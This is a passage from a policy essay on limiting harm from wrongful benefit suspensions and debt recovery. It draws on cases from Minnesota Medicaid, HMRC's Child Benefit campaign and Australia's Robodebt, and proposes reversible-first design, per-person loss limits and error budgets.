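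Some carers stopped coming to work because their agencies could not promise to pay them. The owner of one agency, with 45 clients, tried to cover the missing shifts himself. Another provider took out a second mortgage to pay staff. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *As Minnesota cracks down on fraud, some lawful social service providers struggle* describes a woman with dementia left alone at home without her aides, though it also attributes the industry's troubles to the closure of a large insurer and an immigration crackdown.

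The state's Medicaid director said in January that the first round of checks had rejected about 20 claims. The department later put the number at more than 70, out of roughly 100,000 claims it processed every two weeks, and said it had flagged none of them for fraud, according to KFGO. The rejected claims were about 0.07% of the total. False claims could have passed if their paperwork was in order, so the true share of improper claims was probably higher. But even if the check caught only one improper claim in a hundred, 93% of the claims would have been proper.

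The federal government also froze money. CMS held back $549.7 million from Minnesota between February and July 2026, according to KFF's *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026). In November it released $131.0 million and permanently refused $112.8 million, subject to appeal, after 78 of 330 sampled claims failed its review. CMS said such freezes did not affect anyone's benefits, according to Reuters' *Administration pauses $1B in Medicaid payments to Minnesota, California* (2026). This is more plausible for a freeze on a state, which can move money between budgets for a while, than for one on a small care agency, which has less money to absorb it.

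### The case for stopping payments

Agencies rarely recover money they pay out wrongly. The Supreme Court conceded this about welfare recipients in Goldberg, and in Mathews it doubted that the government would recover much from disabled workers. Recovery is even less likely from a company that exists only to submit false claims, because its owners can empty its accounts and close it.

Fraud can also grow while investigators work. Suppose a ring takes £100,000 in the first month of an investigation and increases its claims by 20% a month. It would take £993,000 over six months and nearly £4 million over twelve. Minnesota's autism programme grew from $83 million in 2021 to $342 million in 2024, according to Alpha News, a conservative outlet, or about 60% a year. Some of that growth may have been genuine demand, but prosecutors have charged several people with defrauding the programme. Mehmet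 Oz, the head of CMS, described the federal freeze as "padlocking the jar", in remarks reprinted in the Minnesota Medical Association's *Federal Government Holds $259M in Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026).

Continuing to pay a fraudulent provider doesn't protect its clients either. If it bills for care it never gives, they lose no care when the payments stop. CBS News' *Clients suffering as Minnesota revalidates 5,000 Medicaid providers amid fraud crisis* describes Richelle Smith, who became homeless with her baby after a company she had trusted to house her turned out, in her words, to be a fraud. Federal prosecutors have charged its owner with stealing $1.4 million.

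It is uncertain how much of the spending was fraudulent. Joe Thompson, a former federal prosecutor, suspected at least $9 billion of fraud in the 14 services since 2018. Optum found that $52.3 million of the $9.4 billion in claims between January 2022 and October 2025 clearly broke stated policy, according to KNOX. Optum worked from claims, and a claim for care that never took place can look normal. No court has tested Thompson's figure.

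Even a high total loss would not justify withholding money from every provider of a service, because most of the loss could come from a few of them. Flags alone don't identify those providers. Optum flagged over 90% of past autism claims, and the department later said that many of the claims Optum had flagged across the programmes were not problematic, according to CBS News' *Minnesota watchdog urges stronger safeguards against Medicaid fraud*.

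### A default with a narrow exception

These cases suggest a rule in which a halt freezes adverse actions by default. An agency could still withhold a payment under four conditions:

- Staff have specific evidence about the person or company, such as bills for home visits on days when the client was in hospital.
- The money is unlikely to come back.
- Anyone entitled to the money or care continues to receive it, from another provider if necessary.
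- The hold ends on a fixed date unless a second official renews it.

Some laws already treat suspected fraud differently. Medicaid rules let states shorten a person's notice from ten days to five when they have evidence of probable fraud, according to the eCFR, but the person can still ask for a hearing.

In the Medicaid case of 2023, the rule would have given the same result as CMS's order. In Minnesota, it would have prevented the freeze of 30 December, because membership of a risky industry isn't specific evidence. The state could have held the claims that failed Optum's check and paid the others. If the check wasn't ready, the state would have paid first and reviewed later. That would have put about $2.9 million at risk, the value of the pre-payment findings that Optum had reported by 15 January, according to its *Phase 1 Summary Report* (2026).

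The rule is harder to apply to two other Minnesota companies, Joy Home Healthcare and Hennepin Autism Center. The department stopped paying them because of an owner's connection to Feeding Our Future, a $300 million pandemic fraud, and both closed after several months, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota investigators are halting payments earlier and longer when fraud is suspected*. The connection might count as specific evidence, so the rule could allow a short hold. The department would then have to justify a renewal and find other carers for the clients. The drawback is that payments to a guilty company would resume if investigators missed the deadline.

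The rule also has to cover the removal of providers, since that stops their payments too. In 2026 Minnesota re-examined more than 5,000 high-risk provider locations. By late May it had approved 1,009 and removed 1,151, sometimes for late or incomplete paperwork, according to CBS News' *Medical services in limbo for thousands of providers amid Minnesota fraud crisis*. One autism provider said officials had told it to keep operating without payment during its appeal. On 10 June the department announced in *Information about payment suspension lift for providers* (2026) that it would resume payments to providers who had appealed by 9 June, "for continuity of care". This was close to aid paid pending, but it came after providers had already gone without money.

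An exception for suspected fraud tends to widen when politicians are under pressure. Minnesota withheld payments more often in the year to February 2026 than in any of the previous four years, and in many cases no police investigation was open. A cap could also help here. If an agency could hold the payments of at most 1% of recipients or companies at once, staff would have to pick the strongest cases. Raising the limit during a large organised attack would require a senior official's approval.

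Freezing adverse actions does little for new applicants, because eligible people still have no money when an agency stops issuing denials. A state may also lose little by refusing them, since the food benefit reviews attach no cost share to its sample of denials. A halt that covers denials therefore needs provisional payments, or enough staff to decide the waiting cases by hand.

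## Reversible-first design: delaying and undoing a decision

A halt stops new adverse actions but does not help people whose payments the agency has already cut by mistake. Reversible-first design makes such mistakes easier to prevent and correct by putting the steps the agency can undo first and those it cannot undo last. An agency that doubts a claim might search its own records, then write to the claimant, then pause the payments, and only then end the claim and pass any debt to a collector.

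People use "undo" for three different things:

- Undoing the record means changing a claim from "suspended" back to "active".
- Repaying the money means sending the payments that the person missed.
- Repairing the harm means dealing with what happened in the meantime, such as a bank charge, a loan or an eviction.

An agency can change a record in seconds and repay money in days, but it can repair only some of the harm. Its computers show the claim as normal once the record has changed, so managers can easily believe the repair is complete.

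### Origins in databases and software

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Suppose a bank moves £100 from one account to another. If the computer failed after subtracting the money from the first account but before adding it to the second, the £100 would disappear. To prevent this, the database first writes the old balances to a log. After a failure, it restores them from the log, which is called a rollback.

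Once both changes are complete, the database commits the transaction and can no longer roll it back. If the bank later finds that it paid the wrong person, it needs a compensating transaction, a new transfer that moves the money back. This may fail if the recipient has already spent it.

The American computer scientist Jim Gray pointed out in 1981 that some actions in the physical world can't be undone. A cash machine can't take back notes that a customer has walked away with, so it checks the balance and records the withdrawal before handing over the notes. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem extended the idea to processes too long for one transaction. They split the process into steps and paired each with a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first, in that order.

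Software engineers also use "rollback" for replacing a faulty new version of a program with the previous one. This helps only if the previous version is safe. When Knight Capital's technicians removed their new code, they activated the old fault on seven more servers. A rollback restores the program but does not reverse what the program did. If a benefits agency reinstalls last month's rule, it still has to deal with every letter it sent under this month's rule.

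### How an agency can build it in

A notice period is a delay between telling someone about a decision and putting it into effect. If the person shows during that period that the decision is wrong, the agency has nothing to repay. A notice period therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions that take effect, while quick correction afterward reduces the loss from those that do.

The decision should be provisional during the notice period. Databases hide unfinished changes from other programs, which might otherwise act on a balance that is about to change back. Similarly, an agency shouldn't tell debt collectors, credit agencies or other departments about a provisional decision, because one benefit often affects another. In New Zealand, for example, pensioners who missed a review of one payment also lost their Winter Energy Payment.

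The agency also needs to store a copy of the claim as it was before the decision, including the amount, the payment dates and the evidence. HMRC is now correcting an error in the State Pension figures it used to calculate some people's tax. According to Marks, about 3.2 million people will receive repayments totalling around £19.3 million without having to claim. That is about £6 each, which few people would have bothered to claim. But HMRC can do this only from the 2020–21 tax year, because it can't reliably find earlier cases in its data. People affected before then have to ask for a review and supply evidence.

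To recall a whole batch, the agency has to label every decision with its batch, the version of the rule and the data file behind it. Staff can then find and reverse all the decisions from a faulty file. Without labels, they may have to search by hand, as New Zealand's ministry did with 51,000 files. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many people had received its 14-page letter, because it could not easily extract the data.

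Every action also needs a named undo action, which the agency writes down and tests before it starts.

| Action | Undo action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a benefit | Resume payments and send the missed ones | Late fees, borrowing, missed rent |
| Demand a debt | Withdraw it in writing and recall it from any collector | Fear, time spent finding old papers |
| Deduct a debt from wages | Stop the deductions and repay them with interest | Bills the person could not pay |
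| Report a debt to a credit agency | Send a correction and confirm that the agency has made it | A loan or tenancy refused in the meantime |
| Pay a claim | Ask for the money back | Money that the recipient has spent or hidden |

An action with no adequate undo action belongs at the end of the process, after the most careful check.

Automatic reinstatement restores payments to everyone who passes a simple check of the agency's own records, including people who never call or appeal. This check can be less strict than the one for stopping a payment, because a wrongly restored benefit costs a few weeks of payments and the agency can stop it again.

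### HMRC's two rollouts

In 2025 HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments before asking for evidence. It announced on 6 November 2025 that it would reverse this order, in a statement carried by Revenuebenefits' *HMRC* (2025). The new process began in March 2026. The table compares the two processes as the National Audit Office describes them.

| Step | From August 2025 | From March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
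| Payroll check | At the end of the enquiry | Before any letter |
| First letter | Payments stop at once | Payments continue for at least a month |
| No reply after a month | HMRC ends the benefit | HMRC suspends payments and allows another month |
| Still no reply | | HMRC ends the benefit and calculates any overpayment |
| Usual proof of residence | Four kinds of document | Two kinds |

HMRC had suspended payments immediately because it did so in similar small campaigns. Under the new process, an eligible family that replies in time loses no money. HMRC expects to suspend payments only for people who don't respond, typically for up to five weeks before it ends the benefit.

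HMRC also had to undo the suspensions it had already made. According to the ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, it decided on 29 October to bring back the payroll check and finished running it on every open case on 14 November. If the check showed that someone was still working in the UK, HMRC restarted their payments and paid the arrears without contacting them. It reinstated 5,327 families this way in just over two weeks. Staff would have needed about four months to get through the same number at the pace they had been closing enquiries.

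Other families could confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. Marks called this a "very high-trust model" in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries in which it found the family eligible by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December. The remaining 7%, about 1,000 families, had waited at least two months. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average.

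About 20,800 enquiries were still open at the end of October, according to Marks. HMRC could instead have resumed all those payments and started again with a month's notice. About 11,900 eligible families would have had their money back at once, but HMRC would also have paid about 8,700 ineligible people for another month, at a cost of roughly £1.5 million.

### What repayment cannot repair

HMRC paid the arrears to families it found eligible, but it offered compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, an average of about £63 each. They made up about one in 280 of the families whose payments it had wrongly suspended. HMRC pointed to these figures and to a low level of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. The low numbers may mean most families came to little harm, but they also depend on people knowing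 they could ask and having the energy to do so. The same campaign produced more than 22,500 calls.

Repayment helps least when other people have already acted on the decision. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a tenant's benefit of £700 a month and she misses two rent payments. Her landlord evicts her, and a month later the agency sends her £1,400. Her record is now correct and she has been repaid in full, but she has lost her home and needs a deposit for another. The agency might have prevented the eviction if its undo action had included a letter, sent early enough, promising the landlord payment by a fixed date. After the eviction, it can pay for the move and the deposit, but it can't return her child to the old school in the middle of a term.

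A debt notice can do harm before any money changes hands. If an agency tells a woman that she owes £2,400 and withdraws the claim a week later, it has nothing to repay, but she has spent the week worrying. A longer notice period would only have prolonged the worry. Australia's Robodebt refunds could not help people who had died by suicide after the government raised alleged debts against them. Because an agency can't undo the effects of a debt notice, it has to check the claim before sending one. The first letter should also ask a question, such as whether the recipient still worked for a certain employer in May, without accusing them of owing money.

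HMRC's letters caused distress too. Some claimants told journalists about repayment demands, and some found the requests for evidence intrusive. Sharna Vincent's family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but missed it because of a serious illness, and HMRC wrote to her about it two years later, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child*. HMRC told Simon Pilbrow it had no record of his return from a five-day holiday in Vienna, also in 2023, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. A month's notice would have kept their payments going, but they would still have had to explain old journeys to HMRC.

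A person owed a refund may also die before it arrives. Some of the people whose State Pension HMRC has taxed wrongly since 2020 will have died. HMRC plans to make many of its repayments by adjusting tax codes, which can't repay someone who has died. The money belongs to the person's estate, but an executor is unlikely to reopen an estate for £6. For larger sums, the agency could look for the executor itself. If it had accused the person of fraud or of owing money, it should also write to the family to withdraw the accusation, which may matter more to them than the refund.

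People who never contest a decision are the hardest to help, because they may be silent for several reasons. Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC deemed people who answered neither calls nor letters to have left the country. Many of them probably had. HMRC had found about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December 2025 and about 9,600 by the end of February. The total then fell to 9,300 by late July, as some people asked for a review and sent more evidence. These figures don't show how many others were eligible but never asked for a review. A self-employed parent who missed the letters could have lost the benefit, because the payroll check doesn't cover self-employed people.

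An agency could estimate how many such people there are by taking a random sample of those who never replied and trying to trace them through schools or other public records.

Easier replies would also help. In 2026, HMRC asked about 1.5 million parents whether their teenagers were staying in education, and they could answer in minutes online, by post or by telephone, according to HMRC's *Extend Child Benefit for your teen before 31 August*. But HMRC still stops payments to anyone who misses the deadline. Parents whose children have left school have little reason to reply, so a missing reply is some evidence that the child has left, but HMRC can't distinguish those parents from ones who never opened the letter.

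### Whether easy undoing encourages carelessness

Officials who believe they can reverse any mistake may check less before they act. HMRC's campaign gives this objection some support. Before the launch, HMRC assessed the effect on eligible claimants as a "small additional administrational burden", although it was about to stop their payments. It also moved the payroll check to the end of the process, relying on later correction instead of an early check, though a shortage of experienced staff probably influenced that choice more.

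However, officials can also be careless with decisions that are hard to undo. Robodebt had no quick way to reverse its debts, and the department still launched it without a proper evaluation. Officials can even become more willing to admit a mistake when a decision is easy to undo, because correcting it is less of a burden.

Reversible design becomes dangerous when an agency treats reversal as harmless. The agency can take the harm into account by publishing the number of reversals and the average time to reinstate, and by paying a fixed sum to everyone it wrongly suspends. Paying £25 to each of the 14,400 eligible families would have cost HMRC £360,000, or 0.6% of its estimated savings from the campaign. £25 would not compensate a family for serious harm, but the payments would give managers a reason to keep a check that prevents wrongful suspensions.

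### Whether notice helps fraudsters

Critics of notice argue that it lets a fraudster keep collecting money and then disappear. For a regular benefit, the extra loss is easy to estimate:

cost of notice = ineligible people × weekly payment × weeks of notice × share never recovered

HMRC found about 9,300 people ineligible in its first campaign. At £40 a week, giving them all a month's notice would have cost about £1.6 million, even if HMRC had recovered nothing. That is less than 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates the campaign saved.

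Suspending a benefit protects future payments but doesn't secure money already paid, which is most of what a long-term fraudster has gained. Someone who left the country five years ago and kept claiming £40 a week would have received about £10,400. Advance notice gives that person time to empty a bank account, but so did HMRC's old process, because the letter announcing the suspension also alerted the claimant.

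HMRC has continued to find ineligible claimants since it began giving notice. But it restored the payroll check at the same time, so the results of the restart can't show the effect of notice alone. They also don't show how many ineligible people used the extra month to hide money.

Notice works badly for one-off payments. If an agency pays a false claim for a £5,000 grant and then gives a month's notice that it wants the money back, it will probably recover very little. The agency can't undo the payment, so it has to check the claim first. This makes genuine applicants wait, even if they urgently need the grant, but the agency can reduce the harm by paying part of it before the checks are finished.

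## Limits on what one person can lose

A per-person limit fixes in advance the most that an agency can take from anyone, so it protects people before anyone has found a mistake, whereas a refund helps only afterwards. Unlike a volume cap, it doesn't limit how many people an error reaches. If a faulty data source produces wrong debts for 12,000 people, the limit doesn't reduce that number, but it restricts what each person can lose, even if nobody notices the fault for a year. The limit can apply to the share of a benefit that the agency withholds, the number of years it looks back, or the size of the debt.

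### How much of a benefit an agency may withhold

An agency that thinks it has paid someone too much can recover the money from later payments. Suppose a woman's only income is a benefit of $1,600 a month, her rent is $900, and the agency's software wrongly records that she owes $4,800. The time she spends on a reduced income is:

months of reduced income = debt ÷ (monthly benefit × share withheld)

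| Share withheld | Taken each month | Left to live on | Months until she has repaid it all | Taken if the agency finds its mistake after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 | $1,440 | 30 | $480 |
| 50% | $800 | $800 | 6 | $2,400 |
| 100% | $1,600 | $0 | 3 | $4,800 |

At 50%, she can't pay her rent. If the same fault affected 12,000 people like her, the agency would wrongly take $5.8 million in three months at the lowest rate and $57.6 million at the highest.

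The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, has announced three default rates since 2024 for withholding benefits to recover overpayments. In March 2024 it cut the rate from 100% to 10%, or $10 if that was more, according to its *SSA Eliminates Overpayment Burden for Social Security Beneficiaries* (2024). A year later it announced a return to 100%. It then set the rate at 50% for notices sent from 25 April 2025, and that rate still applied in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Seniors Could Lose Half Their Social Security Cheques*.

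Under the Social Security Administration's staff instructions, *Change to Title II Overpayment Default Benefit Withholding Rate to 50 Percent*, the computer system automatically applies the 50% rate to most new debts. Withholding normally starts about three months after the agency records the debt. People can ask for a lower rate, a review or a waiver, and the agency stops collecting while it considers a review or waiver. The default therefore matters most for people who never open the agency's letter about the debt.

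When the agency starts collecting a new debt, someone repaying an older one at 10% moves to 50% on all their debts, so a mistaken debt can speed up the recovery of a genuine one. The limit does not protect people who committed fraud.

Programmes for poorer people have lower limits. Supplemental Security Income, which the same agency pays to elderly and disabled people with little money, still has a 10% rate. Federal rules for SNAP have long limited the reduction to 10% of a household's monthly food benefit or $10, whichever is more, unless the household broke the rules deliberately.

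Britain caps the total that can be deducted from a household's Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, to repay all its debts. In April 2025 the government cut the maximum from 25% to 15% of the standard allowance, the basic amount before any additions for children or rent. For a single person aged 25 or over, the allowance is £424.90 a month, according to CPAG's *Universal credit rates* (2026), so the cap is about £64. A single parent with two young children receives £1,033 before any help with rent, so the £64 cap is 6% of their benefit, whereas the American default would take £516.

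Debts that do not fit under the cap are collected later. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026* (2026) reports that 3.3 million households had deductions in May 2026, and that 21% of all households on the benefit were at the cap. The average deduction fell from £67 in May 2025 to £52 in August 2025, which the department's *Universal Credit deductions statistics September 2024 to August 2025* attributes to the lower cap.

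Deductions for child maintenance, and for rent or energy arrears that could lead to eviction or disconnection, can exceed the cap. The cap also does not cover sanctions, which are cuts for breaking the benefit's conditions. Policy in Practice's *Hidden holes deductions and sanctions for people on universal credit* warns that a household can therefore face several reductions at once. If two departments each make a mistake about the same family, a limit on one kind of reduction does not protect the family from the other.

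Both governments can change these figures without going through their legislatures. The British cap comes from departmental policy, according to Shelter's *Check deductions for debts*, and the American agency changed its rate three times in about 13 months. An agency under pressure to recover money can loosen a limit it sets itself, so a limit set in legislation is more reliable.

### How far back an agency may look

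A look-back limit stops an agency from questioning payments older than a set age. Without one, a fault in a data source can produce debts for every year the records cover. Old debts are also harder to dispute. *Centrelinks forever debts must end* (2025), by the independent Australian MP Andrew Wilkie, notes that Australia's tax office requires people to keep their evidence for only five years.

The Australian government used to have six years to start proceedings over a social security debt. Parliament removed the limit in 2016, the year Robodebt began sending 20,000 notices a week. The Royal Commission later recommended restoring it, and saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. The government accepted the recommendation only "in principle" and was still considering it in November 2024, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation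 update* (2024).

In July 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service still described the recommendation as unaddressed (ACOSS, 2025). That August, Wilkie introduced the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025*, which included a six-year limit. The bill was still before the House of Representatives in April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, 2025). He also tried to add the limit to a government bill on social security debts in October 2025.

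The start date of the six-year limit matters as much as its length. If the limit runs from the date of payment, a person can safely throw away payslips after six years. If it runs from the day the agency discovers the overpayment, the agency can use a new data match to claim a debt from 15 years ago and still have six years to collect it.

HMRC's Child Benefit campaign had no effective limit of this kind, so its search of travel records could grow from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned the change and did not notice it until the campaign had begun. The pilot had never tested the longer search, but according to the National Audit Office, it was consistent with HMRC's data-sharing agreement with the Home Office.

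The possible loss per family grew as the window lengthened. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. If HMRC wrongly decided that the family had left the country at the start of the window and demanded back everything it had paid since, the debt would be about £2,300 for a 12-month window and £11,700 for a five-year one. The longer window probably also explains why HMRC questioned families in 2025 about holidays in 2023.

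HMRC did not have to tell the cross-government board that had reviewed the data sharing about changes it made to its process after the pilot. The board now asks agencies once a year to declare any changes, which is too slow for a campaign that opened all its enquiries in three months. If the Home Office's software had blocked searches beyond an approved date, HMRC would have had to ask for a longer window before using one.

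HMRC now deliberately wants a longer search period. Marks told the Treasury Committee in September 2026 that extending it could make up some of the campaign's lost savings. HMRC would not open enquiries about absences that ended before the family claimed the benefit, and would take steps to avoid investigating the same person twice over the same absence. There is a good argument for looking further back, since a family that left four years ago and kept claiming for two children would have received about £9,300, and a 12-month search might miss the case.

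HMRC can search far back without making families prove as much. A recent payslip or a letter from a child's school is good evidence that a family lives in Britain now, which is what HMRC needs to know before it stops future payments. But under its simplified process, HMRC normally asks for bank statements and tickets for the return journey, and few people keep tickets for five years. HMRC could continue the benefit on recent evidence and require stronger evidence from its own staff before it demands repayment for earlier years.

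### Small debts and large ones

Many agencies write off debts too small to be worth collecting. Since 20 March 2026, Australia has automatically waived new social security debts under A$250, according to Services Australia's *Improving how we support people with Centrelink debts* (2026). The threshold had been A$200 for 30 years and will now rise with prices. The government expected the change to clear about 1.2 million debts in 2025–26, according to Huang's *Government wipes 1.2 million Centrelink debts as waiver threshold raised*. Services Australia says people must still repay debts it raised before 20 March, so most of the 1.2 million were presumably cases it had not yet decided.

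A waiver also limits the harm from small faults. If a rounding error produced debts of A$40 for 50,000 people, none of them would have to pay or appeal. A waiver does little about larger faults. Robodebt's refunds averaged about A$1,960 a person, so a threshold of A$250 would have removed only a small part of the money. The threshold also means that someone who owes A$249 pays nothing while someone who owes A$251 pays it all. Waiving the first A$250 of every debt would avoid this, but it would cost the agency far more.

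A second threshold could cap the debt that software may raise without a human decision. Wilkie's 2025 bill would require human oversight of debts above A$2,000 before they take effect, and of any decision that cancels a benefit, according to a speech reprinted in The Australia Institute's *The independent member for Indi, Helen Haines, seconds Andrew Wilkie's bill* (2025). No comparable threshold appears to be in force in Australia, Britain or the United States. Another Australian bill, introduced in 2026, would require human oversight of automated decisions more generally, but the government had not committed to such safeguards, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

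A threshold of A$2,000 for human review is probably too high, since the average Robodebt refund was just below it. Software could also split one debt of A$6,000 into four of A$1,500, one for each year, and avoid the check every time. The American market access rule addresses the same problem by adding up a broker's small orders, and an agency could add up everything it claims from one person in a year. The person making the decision also has to consider some new evidence. Although HMRC's staff formally made each decision to suspend payments, they still suspended them for thousands of eligible families.

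### What slower recovery costs

A low withholding rate costs the public money. Returning from 10% to 100% would have recovered about $7 billion more over ten years, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security to Reinstate Overpayment Recovery Rate* (2025). That averages about $700 million a year, less than 0.1% of the more than $1 trillion the agency pays out annually. At the lower rate, the agency would never recover some of this money because some people would die before repaying it. An 80-year-old who owes $30,000 and receives $1,600 a month would need more than 15 years to repay it at 10%, and just over three years at 50%.

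In Britain, the lower cap leaves 1.2 million households with an average of £420 more a year, according to Public Sector Executive's *Millions of households set to benefit from Universal Credit change*. That totals about £500 million a year, but the households will still have to repay most of it later. Some of it is owed to landlords and energy companies, who will also wait longer to be paid.

Long repayment is a burden for the debtor too. A person who repays a $6,000 debt at $10 a month will need 50 years, and the Social Security Administration has a special procedure for recoveries that will continue past 2073. A low default with the option of paying faster helps with smaller debts, because people who can afford larger payments can finish early. For larger debts, the agency could write off whatever remains after a fixed period. This would also turn a monthly limit into a limit on the total:

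most that one person can lose = monthly benefit × share withheld × months allowed

If the agency deducts 10% of a $1,600 monthly benefit for up to five years, the most the recipient could lose is $9,600. The agency would forgive part of some genuine debts, so it would have to exclude fraud from this limit.

Small deductions can also keep a wrong debt in place. The woman who loses $160 a month may decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble, while losing $800 would force her to appeal. If fewer people complain, the agency takes longer to discover the fault. One person still loses less at the 10% rate unless discovery takes more than five times as long as it would at 50%. The threshold is lower for the total taken from everyone. If wrong debts arrive at a steady rate, both the number of people paying and the time they have been paying grow, so the total increases with the square of the time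 to discovery. If the agency would have found the fault after three months at 50%, the 10% rate takes more money in total once discovery takes longer than about 6.7 months (3 × √5).

That comparison counts only money, and taking $800 from one month's rent does more harm than taking $160 in each of five months. It also assumes that the agency relies on complaints to find the fault, whereas a random sample of debts would reveal it at the same speed whatever the rate. Making it easy and safe to object also helps, but Australia is stricter with people who object than the United States is. According to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, Australia by default keeps collecting a debt while officials review it, so a person who objects to a mistaken debt keeps losing money until the review ends.

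## Error budgets for wrongful decisions

An error budget limits how many people an agency can wrong in a given period before it has to slow down or stop, whereas a per-person limit restricts what it can take from one person. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's online services running, use error budgets to settle arguments about how fast to change software.

### How Google uses one

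Google doesn't aim for services that never fail. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its engineers' book, explains that one more small gain in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the last. Users may not notice the gain either, because someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Managers therefore choose a target below 100%, and the budget is the failure that the target leaves room for:

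error budget = 1 − target

A service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully has an error budget of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests. A monitoring system counts the failures, and developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Google judges developers largely on how quickly they release software and reliability engineers on how rarely services fail, so the two groups tend to disagree about how much risk to take. Agreeing on a budget lets them settle this before anyone proposes a release.

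Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), if a service has exceeded its error budget in the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. Any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written inquiry into its cause. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the figures. Stopping releases helps because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, but Google Cloud (2018) treats a freeze as a last resort.

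Engineers also watch how fast a service is using its budget:

burn rate = error rate ÷ error budget

A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* (service level objectives, or targets) recommends calling an engineer at once if a service uses 2% of its monthly budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, someone can look at it the next working day.

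### A budget for suspensions

Suppose an agency suspends benefits 10,000 times a month and aims to get 99% of those decisions right. Its error budget is the remaining 1%, or 100 wrongful suspensions a month. If a faulty data source makes 20% of suspensions wrong, the agency uses up the budget after 500 suspensions, which takes a day and a half at an even pace of 333 a day.

| Share of suspensions wrong | Burn rate | Budget lasts | Wrongful suspensions in a month without a halt |
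|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 30 days | 100 |
| 2% | 2 | 15 days | 200 |
| 5% | 5 | 6 days | 500 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.5 days | 2,000 |

Google's freeze stops new releases while the existing service keeps running. If the agency did only that, its faulty process would still issue the month's remaining 9,500 suspensions, 1,900 of them wrongful. An agency therefore needs two responses. At a high burn rate, it should stop suspending people, as a circuit breaker would. At a burn rate slightly above 1, it can continue at its current volume but should not add data sources, groups of claimants or cases until the rate falls. Repairs and reinstatements should go ahead in both cases.

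### What the agency needs first

Google's monitoring detects a failed request within seconds, but an agency has to look for its wrongful suspensions. Suppose reviewers check 20 random suspensions each day and halt the process if they find two wrong. At a 20% error rate, they have a 93% chance of halting it on the first day. At a 1% error rate, they would halt it unnecessarily about once every two months. But if they need a week to get payslips and bank records, the agency will have issued about 2,330 suspensions by then. At a 20% error rate, about 470 of those would be wrongful, which would use up almost five months' error budget.

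*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which AI decisions to review. Reviewers check every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and a small random share of the rest. Each error that a random check finds raises the threshold sharply, so reviewers see more cases, while an error among the low-scoring cases lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near a level chosen in advance, whatever pattern the errors follow. The number that escape still grows with the total number of errors. If the level is 5%, about 100 errors escape when there are 2,000, and about 200 when there are 4,000.

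The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. With random checks on 5% of cases and a typical-looking step size of 0.1, the share of errors that escape could differ from the chosen level by 1.5 percentage points after 2,000 errors and by 30 points after 100. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors. They tested their methods on tasks such as screening harmful requests to chatbots, where the right answer is available sooner than in a benefit dispute.

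The agency also has to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, 39% of the claimants suspended were eligible, but they made up only 0.7% of all the claimants whose travel HMRC had checked. The same mistakes would therefore exceed a 1% budget based on suspensions but not one based on checks. Suspensions are the better base, because an agency could otherwise lower its error rate just by checking more records. The agency should also count suspending an eligible person during an enquiry as wrongful, since the family still goes without the money.

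Finally, someone must have a duty to act when the budget runs out. Google concedes that its system works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. In an agency, the person with that authority can't be the manager who has to deliver the savings. It could be an official outside the campaign whom the agency head can overrule only in a published letter.

### The case for stating a tolerance

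The first of the argument's three premises is that no agency can avoid all errors. The White House budget office accepts this in the US government's rules on internal control (OMB 2026). Its covering letter asks managers to "eradicate" risks, but the rules require only "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance" and state that measures against risk should be worth their cost. An agency could avoid every wrongful suspension by suspending nobody, but it would then keep paying people who aren't entitled to the money. The premise therefore holds for any agency that acts against improper payments.

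An agency that sets no limit on wrongful decisions still has one in practice, which is the error rate at which it stops. HMRC set no limit on wrongful suspensions before its 2025 campaign, and 59% of the people it suspended proved eligible. Its officials can fairly say they never chose that rate, and they would probably have set a much lower limit, which is a reason to write one down. A limit of 1% of the 23,794 suspensions would have allowed about 238 wrongful ones, and HMRC would have reached it after about 400 suspensions, within the first few weeks.

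The third premise is that other people can enforce a stated tolerance. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said that HMRC hadn't struck the right balance between detecting fraud and managing the effects on claimants. He could say so only after the event, and he had no agreed figure to compare the campaign with. A published budget would have let MPs ask in September whether HMRC was keeping to it. This is the weakest of the premises, because governments sometimes exceed their published limits for years.

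### Whether a wrong can have a budget

A failed web request usually delays the user by a few seconds, but a wrongful suspension takes away money the person is legally entitled to. The person is no less entitled to it because the agency treated 99 other people correctly. Green points out that people often get no notice of automated decisions and no meaningful chance to challenge them, and that rigid rules conflict with the principle that governments should consider individual circumstances. An error budget could make this worse if officials began to treat complaints as part of the expected 1%.

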